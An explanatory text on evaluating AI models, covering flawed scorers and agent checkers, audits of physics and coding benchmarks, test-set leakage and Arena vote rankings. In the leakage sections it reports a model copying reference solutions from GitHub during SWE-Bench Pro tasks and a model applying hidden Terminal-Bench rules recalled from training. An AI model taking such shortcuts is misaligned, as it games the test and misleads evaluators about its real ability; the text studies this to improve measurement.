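The tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, show how much a small programming error can matter. The scorer deletes decimal points before it reads a number. When a model answered $259,487.13, the scorer read 25,948,713 and rejected it, because the reference was $259,487. It would have accepted $2,594.87, which is a hundred times too small. Xiao and Cai corrected the scorer and rescored the same responses. The number of accepted answers out of 96 rose from 8 to 91 for Haiku 5.5, from 8 to 88 for Gemma 4 31B and from 9 to 87 for GPT6 Luna, which moved Luna from first place to last.

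The scorer had a second fault. When the correct tax was zero, its formula rejected every answer it could read, including zero. Testing it on the 96 reference answers would have exposed this, because only 92 of them pass. But that test would have missed the deleted decimal point, since the reference answers are in whole dollars. A better test gives a checker each reference answer in several forms, such as with cents, with a currency sign and inside a sentence.

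A scorer can also judge each answer correctly but average the scores wrongly. The official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, leaves out any question for which it has no answer from the model. In Xiao and Cai's test, Gemma 4 31B gave no usable answer to 53 of 285 questions and scored 58.0%, almost the same as Haiku 5.5, which answered all 285 and scored 58.6%. Counting the missing answers as wrong reduced Gemma's score to 47.2%.

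Checkers for agents often accept incorrect results, because a long task has many requirements and each needs its own test. In one WorkArena++ task, the agent must schedule requests no more than an hour apart. The checker applies the one-hour limit to tasks with the label "tight", but this task's label is "tight priority", so it gets the default limit of 24 hours. When Xiao and Cai gave the checker a schedule with a two-hour gap, the checker accepted it.

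In TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether a budget of $10,000 covers them. The checker verifies only the totals, so replies that omitted the budget verdicts or reversed all three received full credit. Another task requires correct password records for five users. The check on the file counts correct rows but ignores which user each belongs to, so five copies of one user's record pass. Xiao and Cai wrote these outputs themselves, so the tests show that the checkers can accept incomplete work but not how often real agents benefit.

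Before using any checker, an evaluator can test it by taking an output that meets every requirement, breaking one requirement at a time, and confirming that the checker rejects each broken version. For the loan page, one version could ignore the loan term and another could show the right payment only after a second click.

### Auditing a sample of verdicts

Constructed outputs expose only the faults that somebody thought to look for. To find others, the evaluator has experts review a sample of the checker's verdicts on real outputs, both passes and failures.

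The experts should first decide whether each output is correct without seeing the checker's verdict or the model's name. They will be inclined to look for a mistake if they know the output failed, and may excuse one if they know a famous model wrote it. Two experts should review each output separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The evaluator can then compare their judgements with the checker's verdicts and attribute each wrong or disputed result to the model, the checker or the benchmark. A benchmark error is a wrong reference answer or a question that doesn't have one definite answer.

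The evaluator then makes repairs. If only a reference answer or the checker changes, the stored outputs can be scored again. If the wording of a question changes, the models have to answer it again.

The sample needs passes as well as failures. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks and passes 720, and that a complete review would find this:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 630 | 70 |
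| Wrong | 90 | 210 |

The true accuracy is 70%. An audit of the failures alone would restore the 70 correct outputs and raise the score from 72% to 79%. An audit of the passes alone would remove the 90 wrong ones and lower the score from 72% to 63%. Either audit would make the score less accurate, even if the experts made no mistakes.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can repair software and prove the repair correct. Its audit covers only submissions that have already passed, so it can only lower a score. Most published audits can only raise a score because they start from the failures, which are usually fewer and more puzzling.

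Reviewing a sample is enough if the evaluator weights it correctly. If s is the share of outputs that passed, g the share of passes the experts find wrong, and f the share of failures they find correct, then the estimated accuracy is s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f. In the example, g is 12.5% and f is 25%, which gives 70%. With 100 passes and 100 failures in the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 75%. Almost four fifths of the variance comes from the passes, because they make up most of the outputs, so reviewing more passes and fewer failures would narrow the interval.

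### Finding mislabelled items from the pattern of answers

Expert time is expensive, so it helps to know which reference answers are most likely to be wrong. One clue is that weak models get an item "right" and strong models get it "wrong".

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn this into a number. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. For every item, it draws a curve of the chance that a model matches the reference answer:

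chance = floor + (ceiling − floor) × S.

S rises from 0 to 1 as the model's ability passes the item's difficulty. The floor reflects guessing, and the ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model is scored correct. On an ordinary item, the ceiling is close to 1.

Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. With the ceiling at 0, the curve falls as ability rises. They flag an item if the falling curve fits the models' answers better, and rank the flagged items by how much better it fits.

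One audit used the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, and flagged 874 items as suspicious. Excluding items where the best answer is a matter of opinion, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong label. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference did nearly as well, at 91.5%. Some errors came from an older benchmark that a newer one had copied without checking.

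Nobody could review all the items by hand, so another model, GPT-5.4, decided which labels were really wrong, and these percentages depend on its judgement. The method also needs many models. With all 114, 98% of the top 100 items had wrong labels, but with only seven, 71% did.

A high rank does not prove that a label is wrong, because a correctly labelled item produces the same pattern if weak models guess and strong models all make the same tempting mistake. Land and Bikel therefore treat the ranking as a queue for review. The ranking also misses any wrong reference answer that strong models share. Because strong models tend to fail the items in the queue, deleting those at the top will nearly always raise these models' scores.

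### The physics audit

Physicists who use language models in their work have reported better results than the models' benchmark scores suggest. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, for which a team of experts, mostly at Yale University, audited six physics benchmarks. The scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They are averages over four attempts, except the original CritPt score, which an outside firm measured over five.

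| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Questions before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 that the model failed | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 that the model failed | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 that the model failed | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 that the model failed | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
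| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% |

The reviewers examined 250 questions that the model had failed in the first four benchmarks. They attributed 143 failures to the benchmark, 95 to the checker and 12 to the model.

PHYBench shows how a bad checker can distort scores. Its checker counts the edits needed to turn one expression into the other, and it gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), even though that equals the reference, √6P/18. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 20 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, and afterwards both scored about 90%. The audit dropped 13 faulty questions and replaced the checker with a model judge. Dropping the questions could have raised GPT-5.6-Sol only to about 30%, so nearly all of the change came from replacing the checker.

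On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the main problem was the questions and reference answers. The answer to one question about the angles between stars is a ratio of two nonnegative quantities, but the reference answer was −√2. The correct value is 2 − √2. The question's author had derived the right expression and then made an arithmetic mistake. A check for impossible values, like the invariants for the loan payment, would have caught this.

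The size of the rise from 47.3% to 78.7% is not evidence that the audit was right. The reviewers removed 86 questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in the run used to select questions for review. Removing any 86 questions on which a model earned nothing would raise a score of 47.3% to 82.3%, whether or not the questions were faulty. Whether the audit was right depends on how well the reviewers judged the 86 questions.

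There are some reasons to doubt those judgements. The reviewers, doctoral students in physics, saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, so their reviews were not blind. Across the four benchmarks, two people reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29%), and a third person then decided those cases. On HLE-Physics, 13 of the 24 disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the model was at fault.

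Nobody reviewed the 104 HLE-Physics questions that the model had passed, which make up 90% of the 116 that remain. Some may have wrong reference answers that the model matched. If there were ten such questions, and the model had matched the wrong answer every time, removing them would lower the corrected score to about 77%. Skipping the passes does bias the score, but a great many of them would have to be bad to bring it back to 47%. Ansari and colleagues add that the model often solved the excluded questions and lost the mark because of the reference, so the exclusions did not simply remove hard physics.

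The selection could also affect comparisons between models. The team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so it could remove bad questions that had lowered that model's score, but not those that had lowered only its rivals' scores. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were almost level before the audit and three points apart afterwards.

CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory, gives stronger evidence because experts reviewed every question, whether or not the model had passed it. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. The same model judged the answers before and after the review. But only one expert reviewed each question, and adding a missing assumption may make a question slightly easier, even when the reviewer tries to avoid this.

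CritPt's official reference answers are not public, so the reviewers derived their own. One question asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. But GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions with their original wording, which suggests that the wording explains little of why the original score was only 32.3%. The new reference answers, the different grading and the 14 missing questions must account for most of the difference, and their effects are hard to separate. Anthropic made its own corrections to CritPt and measured 88.4% for a different model, Fable 5.1.

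The six audits together are good evidence that the original scores were far too low. The corrected scores are less certain, especially where the team removed questions instead of repairing them.

### The coding audits

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code as it was before the repair, and hidden tests check whether the model's repair works. Some of the tests check that the rest of the software still works. The others check the repair itself. They came with the original repair, and its author wrote them to check that particular solution.

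OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks audited. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring a particular implementation. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to display extra information about the code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, covering work not in the description, as in a task whose description mentions one bug but whose tests cover three.

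The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks in the audit, which did not cover the other 362. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were faulty. They extrapolated from 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, 14 of which they found invalid. Both audits started from tasks that models fail, where overly strict tests are likely to turn up. Neither would have selected a task that looked solved because its test was too easy.

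OpenAI also found signs of leakage in SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

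This audit did look for tests that were too easy, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks and the agents' review in 4.1%. The gap suggests that these tests are harder to spot than ones that are too strict. A strict test produces a failure that somebody can investigate, but after a pass the reviewer has to imagine what the test didn't check.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

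Thin tests can't explain all of these passes. A model that solved every sound task, passed every task with thin tests, and failed all the other broken tasks would score 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. The model scored 80.3%, so some of those other tasks must have been passable. The reviewers may have judged some of them too harshly. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement from the conventions of the surrounding code, or remembered the original fix from its training data.

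The true success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 70%, if the model passed every broken task, to 100%, if it passed as few broken tasks as its score allows. This range assumes that the tests on the sound tasks are thorough and that passing them counts as success, although a project's maintainers might still reject a repair that passes. A second model with a score of 77% could be worse at repairing software, or equally good but less lucky with unstated requirements. To find out, the evaluator would have to compare the two models on the sound tasks alone, after checking a sample of their passes.

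## Keeping test items hidden from the model

*CoEval* (2026) describes an experiment in which memorization reversed the ranking of two models. The experimenters trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorize 200 public science questions. It then answered them all correctly, while a much stronger model, GPT-4o mini, scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o mini scored 81% and the small model 74%. The small model scored 26 points higher on the public questions than on the fresh ones. This gap was already about 10 points before the extra training, perhaps because the public questions were easier, which leaves about 16 points attributable to memorization.

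Developers can also inflate a score without any leakage. If they build twenty versions of a model and release the one that scores best, part of its lead is luck on those particular items. The same thing can happen when companies try many variants on a vote leaderboard. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) measures this inflation in small models that choose from a fixed list of options. The developers' own test panels overestimated every released model's score on private tests by 5.6 to 7.1 points, and ranked two training recipes in the wrong order.

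### Forms of held-out test

An evaluator can hide the checks, the test items, or only the numbers in those items. Each choice prevents some kinds of undeserved pass but not others.

| Form | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden checks on a visible task | Code written to satisfy the particular tests | Recall of a published solution, or of the checks if they leak |
| Private items | Training on the items or tuning to them | Leaks when the evaluator sends the items to a model's operator |
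| Items written after the training cutoff | Training on the items | Older material that contains the answer; training of later models |
| Items regenerated from templates | Recall of particular answers | A routine learned for that template |
| Published hash of a private set | An organiser who changes the items after seeing results | Leakage and faulty items |

SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench both show the model the task but hide the tests. In Terminal-Bench, agents work through a computer's command line. In one task, the agent must write Bach-style chorale harmony for four voices, but the instructions don't say how high or low each voice may go. When Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for this task, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests enforce. An automatic judge found that the model mentioned such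 hidden rules while working on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

A model that knows choral music might guess sensible ranges, so one match is weak evidence. But Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept applying the hidden rule.

A model with internet access may be able to look up answers instead of remembering them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the evaluators blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. In the revised benchmark, an agent can contact nothing except the model that runs it.

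Private items can leak during the test itself, because an evaluator has to send the questions to a closed model's operator, who could keep them. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on screenshots containing private information, rules out a private-set evaluation unless the operator can adequately guarantee that it won't keep or reuse the data.

Even if a question is written after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, the question's source may be in that data, as *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out. For example, an evaluator could write a question today about a ten-year-old court judgment that the model might have memorized. Questions also stop being new as developers train models with later cutoffs. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares old puzzles with 56 recent ones, but the recent puzzles are not new to three of the nine models, given their stated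 cutoffs.

Templates suit the loan task because the reference implementation can calculate the correct payment for any numbers. GSM-Symbolic uses templates for school mathematics, changing the names and quantities in word problems in the style of GSM8K. According to *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), models frequently score worse on the new versions than on the originals. A model can still pass by learning the routine for each template. This is fine if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can calculate loan payments, but not if the score is supposed to show general reasoning.

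A *hash* is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. An organiser who publishes the hash before the test and the items afterwards can therefore prove that the items didn't change. If the items were easy to guess, an outsider could hash each guess and look for a match. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) recommends encrypting the items first and publishing the hash of the encrypted file, which prevents outsiders from checking guesses this way.

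### Evidence of leakage in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first suspected leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, although the task description doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web software it was repairing, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, but it had an unfair advantage either way.

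OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, original fix and tests. It had up to 15 turns to try different prompts, and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published.

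All three models reproduced original fixes or details of the task text:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and a hint that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It wrote the original fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix changed, quoted a comment there word for word, and reproduced the code that the fix removed.
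- Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier and produced details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames.

These examples are strong evidence that the models had been trained on the material. They don't show how much leakage raised the scores, because OpenAI doesn't report the share of tasks each model could recite. A model may also recite a fix under persistent questioning without using it in an ordinary attempt. OpenAI does report evidence that models that had seen a task were more likely to pass it. The same probing of SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

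Simpler tests for leakage can raise false alarms. A common one gives the model the first part of a problem and checks whether it completes the rest exactly. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) tried this with the first 80% of each problem from a 2026 mathematics competition, held after every model in the study had been trained. The test still flagged 6.2% of the problems as leaked, because a model can often guess the last few words.

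Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model no part of the item they were looking for. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants and tend to keep writing after they answer. They let each model continue and compared its output with the rest of the test set. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval exercises with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them.

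### Comparing old items with fresh ones

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can compare scores on old and fresh items. Suppose a model passes 82% of 500 public web tasks and 74% of 200 fresh ones. The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The 95% interval for the gap is therefore about 1 to 15 points, so the gap is probably real but may be tiny. About three quarters of the variance comes from the fresh set because it is smaller. With 500 fresh tasks and the same scores, the interval would run from about 3 to 13 points. Doubling the public set would hardly narrow the interval.

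A real gap can also have causes other than leakage. The fresh tasks may be harder, or may contain more faults because nobody has had time to find them. The developers may have tuned the model to the public tasks without training on them. An older model, trained before the public tasks appeared, can serve as a control. If it scores 61% on the public tasks and 55% on the fresh ones, the fresh tasks are probably about 6 points harder, which leaves only 2 of the 8 points unexplained. But this 2-point estimate combines the noise of four scores, and if their errors were independent, its interval would run from about −9 to 13 points.

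A better design is to write all 700 tasks together and keep a random 200 private, so that the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, divided 1,000 tool-use tasks into public and private halves this way. Only one of 20 models did better on the private half. The public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points, with an average of 8.4 for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones. The public half may have received easier tasks by chance, which could explain why nearly every model did better on it, but is a less natural explanation for the difference between companies. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of memorization.

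Qin and colleagues compared models' scores on 89 coding tasks with their scores on versions in which the requirements or the starting code had changed slightly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Qin and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models overfit to the familiar tasks. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder, and the comparison lacks a control model that could not have seen the originals.

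In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had fifteen models answer prediction market questions, such as whether an event would happen by a given date, by estimating probabilities without searching the internet. On 208 questions, many of them settled before some of the models' training cutoffs, the average forecast of five small models had an error score 35.8% higher than that of ten large commercial ones. On 94 questions settled after every cutoff, the difference was 8.9%. Some of these later questions were collected in a second round, and without them the difference was 13.4%. The large models apparently owed much of their lead to already knowing the outcomes.

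Other comparisons find no such effect. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the 30 public items than on the 112 private ones. *Puzzling-Bench* could not separate leakage from difficulty, because each model's score on the 56 recent puzzles has a standard error of about 7 points.

### When scores fall but the order holds

The best-known comparison of old and fresh items comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for almost ten years. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly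 changed. On ImageNet, the scores fell close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

Models that scored 80% and 70% on the old test would therefore score about 68.6% and 57.5% on the new one. Both lose more than 11 points, and the better model's lead grows slightly.

Recht and colleagues considered three causes: chance, tuning to the old test and a difference between the images. Chance was too small to explain the drop, because a test of 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point. Tuning should have hurt the later models most, since their developers had more earlier results to build on, but those models lost the least. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their candidate images, the scores came back almost to the original ImageNet level. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. A drop of 8 points, as in the web-task example,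 could easily have the same cause.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo of Stanford University argues more generally from this result that a benchmark can be a good compass, showing which of two models is better, even if it is a poor certificate of how good either one is. A developer checking whether this week's version improves on last week's needs only the comparison, and a mistake mostly wastes the developer's own time. A regulator deciding whether a system is fit for release needs to know how good it is, and other people bear the consequences of an error. Koyejo calls the ImageNet result a proof of possibility and argues that trust in a benchmark's ordering has to be established for each benchmark.

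Similar evidence exists for some language benchmarks. In *GIM* (2026), the public and private scores of 47 model configurations correlate at about 0.97. But a correlation across models of very different ability is little help in ranking two models with similar scores. Even on ImageNet, the model in first place on the old test fell to third on the new one, and the model in fourth place, which had trailed it by only 0.4 points, rose to first. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, where the two leaders had each solved 396 of 500 tasks. It found no statistically significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs.

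Even when models' scores are far apart, their ranking can be wrong if some have seen more of the test than others. Qin and colleagues recalculated the scores of four base models on 20 benchmarks, marking as wrong every item that a model had recited. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points on average, while ERNIE lost 16.6, falling from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the recited items without having seen them. The true order may lie somewhere between the two rankings, but the original lead is no longer good evidence that ERNIE was the best model. In Douven's study, the correlation between models' rankings on all 208 questions and on the 94 later ones was only 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, though with so few questions some of the movement must be noise.

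Tuning can have the same effect. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents with public and hidden scenarios. One entry with a high public score scored 26 points lower on the hidden scenarios, while another rose from 45.5 to 63.6. The contest had few scenarios, so luck may also explain part of these changes.

### The price of secrecy

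Keeping test items private prevents outsiders from correcting them. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro and withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark because 731 of the tasks were public, and Dan and colleagues could later repair or retire 480 of them. If the tasks had been private, outsiders would have seen only the scores. A developer who suspected the checker was rejecting correct solutions could not have proved it, and other researchers could not have rerun the test.

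Good records reduce the problem a little. *GUIGuard-Bench* ties each private evaluation to a fixed version of the data, code, prompts and model judge, so its organisers can later determine exactly what they ran. Outsiders still have to trust that the reference answers are right.

Publishing a random half of the items, as Bandi and colleagues did, helps more. If outsiders find faults in 12% of the public half, the private half probably contains a similar share, and the organiser can look for the same kinds of fault there. The public half will gradually leak into training data, but comparing scores on the two halves gives some warning. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has a private test set, a public set and a third set in reserve. The first 13 models tested scored almost the same on the public and private sets, so a later model that does far better on the public set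 has probably trained on it.

An organiser can also keep items secret only until the test is over. Cruz and Aji propose an event modelled on the school science olympiads. A small committee collects and seals the problems, and publishes a hash of the encrypted file. Developers must commit to one version of their model before anyone outside the committee sees a problem, and people who write problems may not enter models. The organisers run every entry with the same software. If they find a scoring error, they disclose it, fix it and rerun all the entries. Afterwards they publish the problems and the scoring code so that anyone can check the results.

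Under this arrangement, a third party runs the test, which is valuable when the alternative is a developer grading its own model on its own private items. The committee has to be competent as well as neutral, because nobody else can catch a bad question until the event is over. Each set of problems also works only once. The next year's problems may be harder, so a drop from 82% to 74% wouldn't show that models had got worse. To compare the two years, the organisers would have to run some of the earlier year's models on the new problems as well.

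## Turning side-by-side votes into a ranking

A website whose visitors type in their own requests keeps getting new test items, and developers can't train on requests that nobody has made yet. One visitor may want a loan calculator in Welsh, and another may want help with an error message from software released last week.

Votes also need no reference answer. A visitor can choose between two loan pages or two letters of condolence without the organiser having to define what makes a good one. Votes directly measure which output people prefer.

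Such a site can also become very large. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

### From a vote to a rating

Arena was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until it took its present name in January 2026. The site sends a visitor's request to two models and shows their replies side by side without naming the models. Under Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model usually has the same chance of being selected. One of the two may be an unreleased model under a code name.

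The visitor can vote that the left reply is better, that the right one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes on 53 models, from April to July 2025. The left reply won 35.8% of the votes, the right one won 36.7%, and the other 27.5% were ties, including "both bad".

Arena discards some votes, such as those where a reply gave away the model's identity. It then fits a *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Each model gets a rating R, and the probability that model A beats model B is

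P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A 50-point lead means winning 57% of the time, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%.

The fitting program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. With those ratings, each model's number of wins equals the number the formula predicts for it against the same opponents. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Because only differences between ratings affect the formula, the organiser has to fix one model's rating. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, note that Chatbot Arena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

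The formula can also compare models that voters have never seen side by side. Suppose model A's loan page beats B's in 60% of votes, and B's beats C's in 60%. Each 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70.4 points, so A is about 141 points ahead of C and should win 69% of votes between the two.

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval for each rating and uses these intervals to calculate each model's range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lower bound is above its upper bound. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above its lower bound. If three models have ratings of 1,500, 1,490 and 1,460, each plus or minus 8, the first two could each rank first or second, and the third can only rank third. Arena treats two models as tied if their ranges of ranks overlap, although its table still lists one above the other.

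### How many votes a ranking needs

For two closely matched models, the 95% margin of error on a win rate from n votes is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n). To get a margin of 2 percentage points, the organiser needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or about 2,400 votes. Ties don't count towards this total, so if 27.5% of votes are ties, visitors have to cast about 3,300.

A margin of 2 percentage points corresponds to about 14 rating points, which is larger than many gaps near the top of a leaderboard. The table below gives the number of direct votes at which the expected lead equals the margin of error.

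| Rating lead | Expected win rate | Votes with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 180 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 45 |

Even with that many votes, the organiser would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many votes.

Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. If all 1,000 votes had a winner and the opponents were well-established models of similar strength, the new model's rating would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The difference between two such new models' ratings would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

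A new model has fewer votes than one that has been on the site for a year. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that found Bradley–Terry rankings accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Arena says its fit reweights the votes, so the ratings stay unbiased however often it selects each model. Reweighting can correct for the choice of opponents, but a model with 1,000 votes will still have a noisier rating than one with 50,000.

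### One scale for every request

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single number captures how good each model is. In the loan example, it predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. If visitors instead prefer C's page to A's, perhaps because C has a chart that A lacks, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No three ratings can reproduce this, so the fitted ratings will misstate at least one pairing.

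A single scale also fails if models are good at different things. Jung and colleagues used language models, with some manual correction, to sort the prompts into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader categories. They ranked the models by win rate in each category and compared that ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance and server administration, but 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for the visible part of websites and 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

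None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company that used the overall table to choose a model for cleaning up its customer records would have passed over all three. Another model, minimax-m1, ranked 19th overall but first on mathematics prompts.

Some of this movement must be noise. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would appear fewer than 100 times in each category, and over a quarter of those votes would be ties. Jung and colleagues limited the noise by pulling estimates from small samples towards the average. But noise can't explain minimax-m1's result in mathematics, where it won 138 of its 168 decided votes. That win rate differed from its rate elsewhere by more than eight standard errors.

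### The mix of prompts and voters

When models have different strengths, their overall ratings depend on what visitors ask. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of votes on software and 40% of votes on everything else. If 30% of the requests concern software, A wins 49% overall and rates 7 points below B. If software's share doubles to 60%, A wins 58% and rates 56 points above B, though neither model has changed.

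About 30% of the prompts in the votes that Jung and colleagues analysed were about software and AI. They take this as a sign that developers and AI specialists were overrepresented among the voters. A ranking based on these votes is therefore more useful to a software company than to a hospital.

Arena has itself changed the mix of requests that people vote on. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it began counting those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the requests in these chats are longer and harder than usual, and more of them involve coding. Arena warned that scores could shift slightly as it added the votes.

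The new votes also had two biases. Visitors favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the formula. If the left reply won 54% of the time between equal models, the formula would attribute about 28 points to its position and none to the model's rating. This method works for biases that Arena has identified and can record for every vote, but it can't correct for the absence of the kinds of people who never visit the site.

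An evaluator can partly solve the problem by choosing a different mix of prompts. Arena publishes separate rankings for several occupations, and one for the 5.5% of prompts that it classes as expert. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users pick categories, read sample prompts and weight each category. A firm that makes tutoring software could drop the coding prompts and give more weight to explanations. A narrower choice leaves fewer votes, so the firm's ranking may suit its purpose but have wide margins of error.

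### Votes that aren't independent

The calculation of 2,400 votes assumes that the votes are independent, which they aren't if a few people vote many times. Suppose 240 visitors each compare the same two models ten times, and the correlation between any two votes by the same person is 0.1. Their 2,400 votes provide only as much information as about 1,260 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points instead of 2.

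Repeated prompts cause the same problem. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of the question "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", which people ask to see if a model will get it wrong. A model that has learned the answer can win repeatedly, but the extra wins are very weak evidence of how good its other replies are.

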